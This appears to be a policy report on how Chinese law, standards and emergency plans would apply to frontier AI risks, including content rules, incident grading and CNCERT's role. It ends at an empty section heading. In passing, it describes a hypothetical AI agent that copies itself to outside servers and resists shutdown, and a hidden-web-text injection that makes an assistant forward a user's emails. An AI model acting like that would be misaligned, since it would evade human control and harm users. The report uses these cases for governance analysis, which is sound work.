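# Chinese proposals for frontier AI emergency response and risk information sharing

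## What content security covers, and what a frontier AI emergency would be

China regulates artificial intelligence mainly through rules on what AI services may publish. A company that offers a chatbot or an image generator to the Chinese public has to keep unlawful material out of its answers and show regulators that it can. Since 2024, Chinese standards bodies, legal scholars and officials have also proposed other measures: emergency plans for AI, ways to track AI incidents, and channels for sharing information about AI risks, including the risk that people lose control of a system. Several of these proposals concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some proposals go well beyond unlawful content, while others still deal mostly with it. To tell them apart, a reader needs to know what the existing rules require, what the key terms mean and how much force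 each kind of Chinese text has.

Four bodies come up often in this report. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) is the main regulator of the internet, data and generative AI. It is both a Communist Party office and a state agency, with a separate name for each role. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) oversees telecoms and industry and runs a national vulnerability database. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, writes most Chinese AI safety standards under CAC guidance. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response centre, monitors cyber incidents, issues warnings and coordinates responses.

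### The duties in the 2023 Interim Measures

Content security means keeping information that Chinese law treats as illegal or harmful out of what a service publishes or generates. The central text for generative AI is the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which the Cyberspace Administration of China issued jointly with six other departments and which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 forbids output that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence or pornography, or spreads false and harmful information. It also requires providers to prevent discrimination and to respect intellectual property and privacy. In the official press Q&A, *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》答记者问*, officials said they acted because of the spread of false information, violations of personal information rights, data security problems and bias.

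Under Article 17, a provider must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capability" (具有舆论属性或者社会动员能力). This requirement depends on the service's potential influence on the public, not on the power of the underlying model. According to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), 1,245 services had completed filing with the national office by 31 October 2026. Another 955 applications had completed registration, a separate procedure at local CAC offices for products that call a model already on file.

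Once a service is running, Article 14 requires a provider that finds unlawful content to stop generating and transmitting it, delete it, retrain or otherwise correct the model, and report to the authorities. A provider that finds a user breaking the law with its service must warn, restrict or cut off that user, keep the records, and report that too. Under Article 19, inspectors can also demand an explanation of a model's training data and algorithms, but must keep any state or trade secrets they learn confidential. Binding Chinese rules therefore already require AI providers to report to the authorities, but only about unlawful content or unlawful use.

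The detail of what assessors look for is in the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a recommended standard with the number GB/T 45654-2025. Its appendix lists 31 risks in five groups:

- eight kinds of content contrary to "socialist core values";
- nine kinds of discrimination;
- five commercial violations, such as disclosing trade secrets;
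- seven violations of other people's rights, such as defamation;
- inaccuracy and unreliability in sensitive uses such as medical information.

A provider builds a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each risk in the first two groups and 20 for each of the rest. The model passes if at least 90 percent of the sampled answers contain none of the 31 risks. The provider also builds two banks of at least 500 questions each, one to test whether the model refuses questions it should refuse and the other to test whether it answers ordinary questions about subjects such as China's history, culture and political system.

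Enforcement has the same emphasis. The first phase of a CAC campaign against abuses of AI applications led to action against more than 14,000 AI products and the removal of over six million items of unlawful information, according to CAC results reported in *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### Why a compliant model can still be dangerous

The list of 31 risks does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control. The closest entries are the promotion of terrorism and a catch-all for other content prohibited by law, and a strict assessor could probably put instructions for a nerve agent under either. But the test checks a sample of answers for forbidden material and does not measure what the model is able to do. If a model writes working attack code for someone with no training, the code may contain nothing about subversion, ethnicity or anyone's reputation.

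The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government-affiliated research institute, tested that ability in 2025. It evaluated fifteen code-generation models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen and found two of them high-risk, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). One of CAICT's concerns was how often non-professionals succeeded in getting complete attack code, which the filing test does not require anyone to check.

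The pass mark is also a problem. Allowing one answer in ten to fail suits harms that are tolerable individually, such as an insult or a wrong date, but a single usable pathogen design could be catastrophic. Article 14 requires deleting such content afterwards, but anyone who has already read it could still use it.

Article 2 of the Interim Measures also exempts companies and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A developer could train a very capable model and run it for months on internal research, with access to the company's own servers, before the rules applied. Loss of control could happen during those months because it doesn't require public users.

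The existing rules are still of some use here. Cyberattacks and weapons-making are crimes, so a provider that notices a user engaging in either must report that user. Under GB/T 45654, providers should also inspect models for backdoors, monitor inputs for attacks and have "model emergency management measures", but the standard doesn't specify what those measures should contain. Zhang and colleagues, most of them at Chinese universities, regard pre-release assessment and continuous monitoring as precedents that regulators could extend to more severe threats, though they accept that the current rules primarily target content and security harms. That seems fair, since regulators can already make companies test models before release but lack a list of tests that includes mass harm.

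### Capability, vulnerability, incident, emergency

A dangerous capability is something a model can do that could cause mass harm. A model that can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon has one, even if nobody has ever asked it to.

Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. For example, a software agent might copy itself to outside servers and keep running after its developer switches off the original.

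A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit, whether or not any harm has yet occurred. If a hidden line of text on a web page can make an AI assistant forward its user's emails to a stranger, the assistant has a vulnerability from the day it goes on sale. An AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or fails in a way that calls for a response, such as the first theft of emails by this route. A developer required to report only incidents would not have to tell the authorities about the flaw until emails had been stolen.

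"Emergency" is the least precisely defined of these terms. Zhang and colleagues use it only for catastrophic outcomes, mainly people using AI to build weapons of mass destruction and an AI system evading its creators and gathering resources for itself. They set the threshold at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted cyberattack that left several provinces without power for a week would clearly count. TC260's 2025 guide to emergency response for generative AI services has four levels of severity and includes much smaller events, such as tampering with one company's model. "Emergency response" in a Chinese document on AI may therefore refer to events of either scale. Zhang and colleagues also say they are more interested in prevention, which they liken to fire-resistant building codes, than in response, which they liken to fire escapes.

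### Anquan, and a similar problem with "loss of control"

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety" and "security", so translators have to pick one. English readers usually take AI safety to be about accidents and misbehaving systems, and AI security to be about hackers or hostile states. GB/T 45654 gives its English title as "Basic security requirements". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University translated it as "Basic Safety Requirements", explaining in a note that the standard mainly discusses accidents and unforeseen problems rather than deliberate abuse. Neither title would lead an English reader to expect a question bank weighted towards political content and discrimination.

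The same happened with China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025, which includes AI in a list of risks that officials should monitor. Zhang and colleagues translate the entry as "artificial intelligence security", which on its own might make a reader think of hacked AI. *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), a Concordia AI newsletter on Chinese AI policy, translates it as "AI safety", which on its own might lead a reader to conclude that Beijing had planned for runaway AI. The Chinese phrase does not show which meaning is intended, so it is better to ignore the English noun and look at the harms that a text lists.

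*Shikong* (失控), "loss of control", also needs careful reading. The Cyberspace Administration of China's *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知* (2025) uses it in a draft rule on chatbots that imitate human personalities and offer emotional interaction. Article 3 calls for tiered supervision of these services to "prevent abuse and loss of control" (防止滥用失控). Here the phrase probably refers to companion products getting out of hand rather than a machine evading shutdown.

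### How much force each kind of text has

China has no dedicated AI statute. Regulators have to rely on other laws, according to *《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法（征求意见稿）》速评* (Jia and Long, 2026), a law firm's note. *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (Xie, Ren and Zhou, 2026) places the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law at the top, with departmental rules and lesser documents for particular uses of AI beneath them. In July 2026 the National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, spoke of speeding up work on an AI law, according to Merits & Tree's digest.

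| Type of text | Who issues it | Force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law (法律) | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Binding | Cybersecurity Law, with provisions on AI risk monitoring since its October 2025 amendment |
| State Council plan | State Council, China's cabinet | Directs government departments, but is not legislation | National Emergency Response Plan (2025) |
| Departmental rule (部门规章) | CAC, MIIT and other departments | Binding, with limited penalties of its own | Interim Measures (2023) |
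| Mandatory standard (GB) | National standards authorities | Compulsory | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | National standards authorities | Voluntary in form | GB/T 45654-2025 |
| Practice guide | TC260 | Advice | Emergency guide for generative AI services (2025) |
| Expert draft | Scholars | None | Scholars' draft AI laws |

Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, the authorities first apply the penalties in the Cybersecurity Law and the other statutes. If those statutes set no penalty, the authorities can issue a warning or public criticism, order a correction and, in serious cases, suspend the service. A departmental rule on frontier risks with no statute behind it would be limited to penalties of similar severity.

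For lower-ranking texts, the formal label can understate their practical weight. GB/T 45654 is formally voluntary, but it is meant to support filing and registration, so a company that wants its chatbot on the market has good reason to meet it. Companies have no such reason to follow a practice guide unless a regulator gives them one. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, which does discuss weapons and loss of control, is also non-binding.

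### Xi Jinping's statements of 2025 and 2026

Speeches by Xi Jinping, China's president and the party's general secretary, fall outside this ranking. They create no duties for companies, but they show officials what the leadership wants.

On 25 April 2025 the Politburo, the party's top 24 officials, held a study session on AI, only its second on the subject after one in October 2018. The standards authorities issued GB/T 45654 the same day. DigiChina's *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI* notes that the fullest public account of what Xi told the session is a summary by the state news agency Xinhua. CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo, Xi Jinping* gives the Chinese text of that summary with an English translation, and Xinhua's *Xi urges promoting healthy and orderly development of AI* (2025) is the official English version. In the summary's key passage, Xi calls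 for faster work on laws, policies and ethical standards, and for China to "build a technology monitoring, risk warning, and emergency response system" (构建技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系) so that AI stays "safe, reliable and controllable" (安全、可靠、可控).

This is one sentence in a summary that is mostly about chips, basic research, talent and industrial uses, and the summary does not use the words "loss of control". Work on emergencies had already begun, as TC260 had released a draft of its emergency guide four months earlier, in December 2024.

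Xi came closer to frontier risk in January 2026, in a Politburo speech on the industries of the future, *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* (Xi, 2026). He repeated the formula about monitoring, warning and response and tied it to "loss of control of technology" (技术失控), ethical failures and misuse of data, but he was discussing new technology in general.

Xi named AI in a speech on 17 July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. The full official text of this speech is available in a bilingual version, Xi (2026), in *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系*, and in Xinhua's English release, Xi (2026), in *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony*. Xi again called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, this time for all countries to build, so that AI "is always under human control". Near the end of the English version, Xi said that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall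 loss of control". The Chinese wording (防范失控的措施越要及时完善) ties this to the pace of AI: the faster AI advances, the more promptly people must improve the measures against loss of control. The English version omits that link.

*Anquan* is ambiguous in this speech too. In the paragraph on keeping AI "secure and controllable" (安全可控), Xi also objected to countries that stretch the idea of national security (国家安全) or put their own security above that of others. The paragraph therefore uses *anquan* in discussing both control over machines and rivalry between states. The phrase that CSIS had translated in 2025 as "safety, reliability, and controllability" became "safe, secure and controllable", with "secure" translating the Chinese word for reliable.

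Observers outside China disagree about how significant the speech is. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that warns of extinction from AI, put it first in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), as a warning that AI could escape human control. The specialists in DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference* were more guarded. Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies called it Xi's first known mention of loss of control specific to AI, but pointed out that "controllable" in Chinese policy can also mean political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. Arcesati thought it unclear whether China's leaders worry about misaligned AI as foreign safety researchers understand it. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group saw a real but subtle shift and attributed it to Chinese models nearing the frontier.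 Lu added that China still requires little of foundation model developers.

Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China predicted more capability testing before release and stricter rules on what Chinese providers can put out, the most testable prediction in the forum. CAC's filing notice of 20 November 2026, four months after the speech, still describes the work as filing under the 2023 Interim Measures and doesn't mention capability tests. This is only weak evidence against Schaefer's forecast, because the notice is routine.

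## The Emergency Response Law and the national emergency plan

Xi's call for monitoring, early warning and emergency response for AI uses the vocabulary of a system China already runs for floods, mine accidents and epidemics. Officials call it "one plan, three systems" (一案三制). The plan is the emergency plan (预案), a document written in advance that sets severity levels, duties and steps for a type of emergency. The three systems are the institutions, the working procedures and the law. *《应急预案数字化指南》解读*, an official commentary on a Shenzhen guide to digital emergency plans, dates the nationwide drive to write such plans to the aftermath of the 2003 SARS epidemic.

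The two highest-level texts in this system are the Emergency Response Law (突发事件应对法) and the National Emergency Response Plan (国家突发事件总体应急预案). The law is a binding statute that China's legislature passed in 2007 and revised in June 2024, with the revision taking effect on 1 November 2024. The party's Central Committee and the State Council jointly issued the plan in February 2025 to replace a 2005 version. The plan directs party and government bodies but is not legislation. The state news agency published the text as the plan's "main contents" (主要内容), so officials may hold a longer version.

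The Emergency Response Law and the published national emergency plan each mention AI once, the law (in Article 56) as a tool for managing emergencies and the plan as something to monitor.

### What counts as an emergency, and who takes charge

Article 2 of the law defines an emergency (突发事件) as an event that happens suddenly, causes or may cause serious harm to society, and requires emergency measures. It must also belong to one of four types, for which the plan gives examples:

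- natural disasters, such as floods and earthquakes;
- accidents (事故灾难), such as industrial, transport and nuclear accidents;
- public health events, such as epidemics and mass poisonings;
- public-order incidents (社会安全事件), such as terrorist attacks, mass unrest and financial shocks.

The law's definition of an emergency includes events that "may cause" harm, which is useful for AI because a software agent that has copied itself to outside servers could qualify before it has hurt anyone. The requirement that an emergency happen "suddenly" is less useful, because if a developer finds over several months that its model has become good at designing pathogens, that is a serious problem but perhaps not an emergency under the law.

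Officials use separate scales for severity, warnings and responses. They grade natural disasters, accidents and public health events as especially major, major, relatively large or ordinary, based on their harm and reach. When officials expect such an event, they issue a red, orange, yellow or blue warning, with red the most serious. Once an event has happened, they set a response level from one to four, with one the highest. Public-order incidents have response levels but no warning colours, and separate rules govern their grading.

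The government of the county where an event occurs responds first and reports to the level above, or higher if necessary. Under the plan, provincial authorities normally direct the response to events first assessed as major or especially major, cities handle relatively large events, and counties handle ordinary ones. If an event crosses administrative boundaries, the affected governments work together or the government above them takes charge. The State Council decides how to deal with especially major events and can set up a national headquarters. Another law or a State Council regulation can put a national department in charge.

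All this assumes an emergency happens in a particular place. If a company in Hangzhou runs its model in data centres in Guizhou and Inner Mongolia for users across the country, it isn't clear which county should act first. The rule on cross-boundary events would probably bring the matter to the central government, but only after someone noticed that several provinces had the same problem.

### The four phases

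The Emergency Response Law divides emergency management into four phases: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and warning, response and rescue, and recovery. TC260 later used the same phases in its AI emergency guide.

In the first phase, governments write plans, hold drills and keep registers of dangerous sites. Article 35 also requires every organisation (所有单位) to identify and deal with its own hazards, and to report to the local authorities, as regulations prescribe, on emergencies that could arise there. This duty covers AI developers with no public users, which the Interim Measures exempt. The duty is vague, though, because the law does not describe what would count as a hazard at an AI company. Articles 36 and 37 require detailed emergency plans from mines, smelters, building firms, handlers of dangerous goods, public transport operators and crowded venues. They do not list AI developers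 or data centres.

Monitoring relies on people's reports as well as instruments. Anyone who discovers an emergency, or abnormal signs that one may be coming, must report it at once. Article 61 forbids delaying, falsifying, concealing or omitting parts of a report, or obstructing someone else's. Under the plan, officials must also immediately report any event that could grow into a major one, even if it does not yet meet the grading standards, a rule that would suit AI well.

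Poor reporting was one reason for revising the law. In December 2021, the State Council's explanation of the draft to the legislature listed six problems, including weak rules on reporting and releasing information, which had made communication less timely and less accurate. China Daily's *New law aims to ensure timely, accurate reporting on emergencies* (2024) stressed prompt disclosure and the ban on concealment. Reuters' *China tightens disaster laws, enhances information control* (2024) highlighted heavier penalties for officials who respond badly and closer government supervision of media coverage.

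The law's text supports both accounts. Article 95 provides for disciplining officials who conceal information. But Article 66 has local governments "manage" news reports about an expected emergency, and Article 97 punishes people who knowingly spread false information about one. In a national response, the headquarters or the party's Central Publicity Department, together with the lead ministry, decides what to release. Information control, which dominates China's AI rules, is therefore also part of its emergency law.

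Companies face different penalties under Article 96, which allows authorities to close a business, suspend or revoke its licence and fine it between 50,000 and 200,000 yuan, or up to one million yuan in especially serious cases. The four grounds are failing to prevent an emergency, leaving a known hazard in place, neglecting emergency equipment and supplies, and failing to organise a rescue. The first three apply only if a "relatively large" or worse emergency follows or the harm spreads. Failing to report is not one of the grounds, so an AI company that repaired a dangerous fault without reporting it would be unlikely to be penalised under this article.

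After a yellow or blue warning, local governments must activate their emergency plans, gather information, consult experts and inform the public. After an orange or red warning, they must also take stronger measures, such as putting rescue teams on standby, guarding important infrastructure, evacuating people or closing places at risk.

The government's powers expand further once an emergency begins. In an accident, the government in charge can ban or restrict the use of equipment, halt business activities that could make the harm worse, and require people with special expertise to help. It can requisition equipment and premises under Article 76. Under Article 83, it can demand information from companies, unless another law provides otherwise, but must keep what it learns strictly confidential. In a public-order incident, it can also control the electricity supply to a given area under Article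 74.

Together, these provisions would let a government shut down a data centre and make the developer's engineers explain what had happened, though nobody wrote them with AI in mind. Article 10 requires measures to be proportionate to the danger, and a runaway model would presumably be dangerous enough to justify a shutdown. A shutdown would not stop copies of the model on servers abroad.

In the recovery phase, the government lifts the emergency measures, assesses the damage, establishes the causes and reports to the level above. Under the plan, the State Council or departments authorised by the central leadership investigate especially major events and must publish their findings in line with the relevant rules. If an AI system caused a disaster in China, such an investigation would be a likely source of a public account of the causes.

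The law does not adapt any of the four phases to AI. Zhang and colleagues want developers to do this for the first two phases through frontier safety policies, in which developers commit in advance to act when a model reaches set levels of dangerous capability.

### The AI wording in the 2025 plan

The plan's only reference to AI is in section 3.2.1, on monitoring. A sentence there instructs localities and departments to improve their monitoring networks and strengthen the "comprehensive monitoring" (综合监测) of more than twenty subjects. The list starts with weather, hydrology and earthquakes, continues with subjects such as dangerous sites, critical infrastructure, infectious diseases, and food and drug safety, and ends with financial anomalies, network data security and AI safety or security, followed by "and so on" (人工智能安全等综合监测).

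The next clause calls for combining professional monitoring with "mass monitoring and prevention" (群测群防), in which ordinary residents watch for signs of danger. The rest of the sentence directs officials to share information, build databases, look for early signs of events that could lead to emergencies, and propose warnings and countermeasures.

English-language accounts often read more into the plan's mention of AI than the Chinese text supports. The Strategist's *China has an AI crisis plan. Australia should, too* (2026), a commentary on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, says the plan listed AI "alongside earthquakes and cyberattacks as a potential national disaster". AI and earthquakes do appear in the same list, but it is a list of things to monitor. It also includes objects in space, traffic conditions, and people's locations and movements, so being on the list does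 not make something a potential national disaster.

Section 1.3 of the plan lists types of emergency, but AI is not among them. Network data security is listed there as a kind of accident and appears in section 3.2.1 as something to monitor, so the drafters could have treated AI the same way.

Zhang and colleagues place AI on a list of areas requiring "mass monitoring and prevention", but in the Chinese, that phrase belongs to the following clause and describes a method of monitoring in general. They also infer that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. This inference has some support, since the passage is meant to catch early signs of emergencies and the drafters evidently thought that AI could contribute to one. But emergencies in Chinese law include "ordinary" events that a county handles by itself, so AI's place on the monitoring list doesn't show that the drafters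 were considering catastrophes.

Concordia AI stays closest to the text, describing the passage as a section on risks that require monitoring and treating the AI entry as a sign that AI is entering emergency planning. Its newsletter adds that on 28 February 2025, three days after the plan's release, a Politburo study session classed AI risks under public security, together with disaster prevention, workplace safety, food and drug safety and cybersecurity. A year later, AI safety entered the national Five-Year Plan for the first time, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026). These documents suggest that AI has become a regular safety concern for the leadership, which it was not in 2005.

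The Strategist calls China the only country with a national-level plan for responding to an AI crisis. Besides the monitoring entry, it cites national guidelines with severity levels and a four-phase process, a description that matches TC260's guide. But the national plan contains no procedures for AI, and those in the TC260 guide are advice to companies. Neither document sets out what a ministry should do if a model escapes its developer's control.

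The entry is only six Chinese characters long and names no specific harms, so it could cover unlawful content as easily as a runaway system. Most of the neighbouring items are physical, biological or economic dangers, which suggests a concern wider than content security, a modest step beyond the Interim Measures.

### Which type an AI emergency would be

Because AI emergencies have no category of their own, they would have to be classified by their consequences. The closest existing category covers cybersecurity, network data security and information security incidents, which the plan counts as accidents and assigns to the CAC to coordinate. The plan's categories would apply to four hypothetical events roughly as follows.

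| Event | Probable type | Coordinating body under the plan |
|---|---|---|
| A model copies itself to outside servers and resists shutdown | Accident (cybersecurity) | CAC |
| Criminals use a model to disable a regional power grid | Accident (cybersecurity) or public-order incident | CAC or Ministry of Public Security |
| Terrorists release a pathogen designed with a model's help | Public health event and public-order incident | National Health Commission and Ministry of Public Security |
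| AI trading agents set off a market crash | Public-order incident (financial) | Ministry of Public Security, though financial regulators would surely be involved |

The plan states that types of emergency often overlap and that officials should handle such cases as a whole. Still, the choice of type affects which warnings exist, which powers apply and which ministry coordinates, and it can affect which statute governs. Cao Yanlin, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Medical Sciences, explains that the Emergency Response Law is the general law, and that special laws such as the one on infectious diseases take precedence over it. Cao recalls that local governments had considerable trouble deciding which of those two laws to apply at the start of the Covid-19 outbreak. Both laws had been in force for years and the event was plainly an epidemic, so it would be even less clear which law applied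 at the start of an AI emergency.

Loss of control is the hardest case to classify. In discussing Australia's arrangements, The Strategist argues that cyber plans are built around breaches of the confidentiality, integrity or availability of systems and data. A model that helps someone make a biological weapon breaches none of these. When a model evades its operator and replicates, the harm comes from the model's own behaviour, not from an intruder. How far this objection applies in China depends on how broadly the CAC's separate plan for cybersecurity incidents defines such incidents.

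### What a dedicated plan would supply

The national plan is general and expressly leaves the operating details to special plans (专项应急预案) for particular emergencies and departmental plans (部门应急预案) for particular ministries. These plans are to set the conditions for activating a national response, the duties of the headquarters and the specific measures to take. Local governments follow the same pattern. Gansu province's 2025 rules on emergency plans, for instance, provide for general, special and departmental plans, as well as plans for townships, companies and villages.

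There is therefore no agreed trigger for an AI emergency. A plan could name one, such as a shutdown command that fails or the discovery of a model on servers where nobody authorised it to run. It would also need thresholds to separate major events from ordinary ones. Zhang and colleagues' threshold of dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage is, by their account, consistent with the top tier of China's natural disaster relief plan. Such figures suit an earthquake, where the damage is visible within hours, but a model that has escaped its developer may have caused no casualties when it would be easiest to stop. Thresholds for loss of control would have to measure something else, perhaps the number of copies or the systems they can access.

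The lead body is also uncertain. The CAC is the obvious choice to lead on anything that resembles a cyber incident, but the plan doesn't name it as the lead for AI, and half of the events in the table would involve other ministries from the start.

The government can still create a new national headquarters during an emergency, with the approval of the central leadership. Under the plan, officials should also raise the response level decisively for extreme events of low probability and high risk (小概率、高风险), a description that fits loss of control well. But China has no prior agreement on how to use its authority. Officials would have to reach one during the event, and that delay could be damaging because software can spread in minutes.

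### Emergency plans in 2026

As of early December 2026, no national or local government in China appears to have published an emergency plan for AI, though a local one could easily have gone unnoticed. In March, the Shanghai Emergency Management Bureau (2026) reported that a new national round of writing and revising emergency plans was fully under way. It gave the city's departments until the end of the month to review special plans more than two years old and, in principle, until the end of the year to revise those that needed it.

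Shanghai's plans show that officials do prepare for new technologies. The city's resilience plan for 2026–2030, issued in July 2026, commits the city to emergency plans for "emerging fields" such as low-altitude aviation, which includes drones. It treats AI only as a tool, proposing eight projects that range from forecasting extreme weather to detecting fire risks in buildings. In June, the State Council released a national plan for modernising the emergency system over the same five years. Xinhua's *China issues plan to advance emergency response system modernization during 2026-2030* (2026) describes its tasks as aimed at workplace safety and disaster prevention and relief.

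Chongqing has come closer to the subject, though in an AI development plan rather than an emergency plan. In July 2026 the Chongqing Municipal People's Government promised to monitor the capabilities of models and to explore limits on the behaviour of highly autonomous agents. It also wants a "circuit-breaker" (熔断) and "one-click control" (一键管控) as part of a citywide cybersecurity system. The passage on capability monitoring then lists automated attacks, privacy violations, false information and fraud, so the capabilities may be fairly ordinary. The circuit-breaker sounds more like an emergency measure, but the plan's safety chapter does not specify what it would switch off, who could use it or under what conditions.

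## The cybersecurity incident plan and the response centre CNCERT

The national emergency plan leaves operating details to special plans, and the special plan closest to AI is the National Cybersecurity Incident Emergency Plan (国家网络安全事件应急预案). The CAC drew it up under its party name and sent it to governments at every level in early January 2017. It published the text on 27 June, according to USITO's *National Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan Released Publicly*, a note from an American technology trade group. The plan implements a requirement of the Cybersecurity Law, but it is an instruction to officials, not legislation. The CAC should in principle review it every year but does not appear to have published a revised version as of early December 2026.

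### What counts as an incident

According to China Daily's bilingual summary (2017), the plan defines a cybersecurity incident as an event that harms networks, information systems or the data in them and has a negative effect on society. The cause can be human action, a hardware or software fault, a natural disaster or something similar. The CAC's 2025 measures on incident reporting use a slightly wider definition, which the CAC's press Q&A says adds network vulnerabilities to the possible causes and "business applications" to the things harmed.

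The definition does not require an intruder, so it covers more AI failures than the Australian cyber plans that The Strategist criticised. An AI agent that misread an instruction and wiped a hospital's records would meet the definition, because that would be a software fault that harmed data. An agent that copied itself onto other companies' servers would probably meet it too. But The Strategist's point about biological weapons also applies in China, because a chatbot that helped someone make one would not harm a network.

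The plan sorts incidents into seven categories: malicious programs, cyberattacks, damage to information, unlawful content, equipment failures, disasters and a residual group. The content category includes using the internet to spread prohibited information, incite demonstrations or "hype sensitive issues" (炒作敏感问题) in ways that endanger national security or social stability. The plan leaves the response to such incidents to a separate plan, as do local versions such as the Cangxi county plan in Sichuan. The rest of the plan mostly covers broken systems and stolen data, so it is already largely separate from content security.

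### The four levels

| Level | Damage to important systems | Warning colour | Who directs the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Especially major (特别重大) | Widespread paralysis, with loss of the ability to do business | Red | A national headquarters |
| Major (重大) | Long interruption or partial paralysis | Orange | The province or ministry concerned |
| Relatively large (较大) | Interruption that clearly reduces efficiency | Yellow | The affected locality or department |
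| Ordinary (一般) | Lesser incidents with some effect | Blue | The affected locality or department |

An incident can also qualify for one of the top three levels if state secrets, sensitive information or key data are lost, stolen, falsified or forged. The level depends on how seriously this threatens national security and social stability. Each of the three levels also covers other incidents of similar severity.

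These descriptions leave officials a lot of discretion. In December 2023 the CAC put figures on them in a draft grading guide attached to its draft reporting measures. Under the draft, an incident would normally be especially major if it did any one of several things, including:

- stopping critical infrastructure completely for six hours, or its main functions for 24;
- disrupting the work and life of more than 30 percent of a province's population;
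- affecting water, power, fuel, heating or transport for more than ten million people;
- leaking the personal information of more than 100 million people;
- causing direct losses of more than 100 million yuan.

According to a translation by China Law Library, the final 2025 measures also have a grading guide, which follows a 2023 national standard. The guide's figures may differ from the draft's.

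The draft's financial threshold is about 14 million dollars, far below the billions that Zhang and colleagues have in mind for an AI emergency. Its criteria for the top level do not include deaths or injuries. The draft does cover content, which the 2017 plan excluded. If hackers deface a government portal or news site with unlawful material, the incident is especially major once users have forwarded the material 100,000 times or viewed it a million times.

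Ministries have copied the same template for their own fields. MIIT issued a plan for the public internet in November 2017. It covers network interruptions, system breakdowns, data leaks and virus infections, according to USITO's *MIIT Issues Cybersecurity Emergency Response Plan for Public Internet*. MIIT later wrote a trial plan for data security incidents in industry and telecoms, again with four levels. TC260's 2025 emergency guide adapts the four-level scale to generative AI.

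### From the first warning to the final report

Every organisation monitors its own networks. Provinces and ministries assess what their organisations find, and must tell the national emergency office inside the CAC about anything that could become a major incident or worse. They can issue orange, yellow and blue warnings for their own area or industry. Only the national office can issue a red warning, and it also handles warnings that affect several provinces or industries. A warning names the type of incident, its likely reach, the precautions to take and the deadline for taking them.

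After a red warning, the national office brings in experts, tracks the situation and prepares countermeasures. The provinces and ministries concerned staff their command centres around the clock, and technical teams stand by. All of this can happen before any damage occurs, which makes the warning stage the most useful part of the plan for AI.

After an incident, the affected organisation must activate its own emergency plan, try to contain the damage and report. For an especially major incident, the government starts a level-one response and sets up a national headquarters with unified command. For a major incident, the province or ministry concerned decides on a level-two response. Lower-level responses follow local or departmental plans. In Shanghai, leaders of the city's party commission for cyberspace choose a commander-in-chief, and the headquarters is set up wherever the incident requires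 (Shanghai Municipality, 2019).

Afterwards, investigators write a report on the cause, nature, impact and responsibility, and propose improvements. They should normally finish within 30 days of the end of the response. The national office organises the investigation of especially major incidents. Provinces and ministries investigate the rest, but must send the national office their reports on major incidents. The plan does not require anyone to publish these reports, so an investigation of an AI failure might stay inside the government.

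The 2025 measures took effect on 1 November 2025 and require operators of critical infrastructure to make a first report within one hour and other operators within four, according to ABI Research's *November Deadline Approaches for Chinese Network Operators' New Cyber Incident Responsibilities*. Mayer Brown's *China's Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures Come into Effect* (2025) traces the underlying reporting duty to earlier laws.

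### CNCERT's position and reach

CNCERT does much of the technical work behind these steps. Its English profile, *National Computer Network Emergency Response Technical Team/Coordination Center of China*, dates its founding to August 2001 and calls it a "non-governmental non-profit cybersecurity technical center". In practice, it belongs to the state. In 2018 the party leadership moved its parent body, a national centre for network and information security, from MIIT to the CAC. The ministries and the CAC, not CNCERT, have the power to give companies orders.

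MIIT still relies on CNCERT. Under the ministry's 2009 measures on sharing network security information, telecoms operators, domain registries, provincial communications offices and the Internet Society of China supply information, which CNCERT collects, analyses and publishes for the ministry. CNCERT also has provincial branches and runs its own vulnerability database, separate from MIIT's.

The WannaCry outbreak of May 2017 illustrates what the monitoring network can detect. WannaCry was ransomware that spread by itself between computers, encrypting their files and demanding payment. Yan Hanbing, then deputy head of operations at CNCERT, gave the centre's figures on the state television programme *Focus Interview* (2017). By midday on 13 May, a day after the outbreak began, CNCERT had detected more than a million attacks and almost 10,000 infected machines. On 14 May it counted over two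 million machines under attack and about 35,000 infected.

CNCERT could produce those numbers because every copy of WannaCry attacked in the same recognisable way. Counting the infections did not prevent them, and many of the victims were internal networks at universities and government departments, where staff had not installed updates because they thought the networks' isolation protected them.

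CNCERT belongs to FIRST, the worldwide association of incident response teams, and helped to found its Asia-Pacific counterpart, APCERT. It also has partnerships with well over a hundred foreign organisations. Response teams use such ties, for example, to ask colleagues in other countries to take down a phishing site or a server that controls infected computers. They could use the same ties to request the shutdown of a server running an escaped AI model, provided both teams agreed on what the model was and why it was dangerous.

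### OpenClaw, February to April 2026

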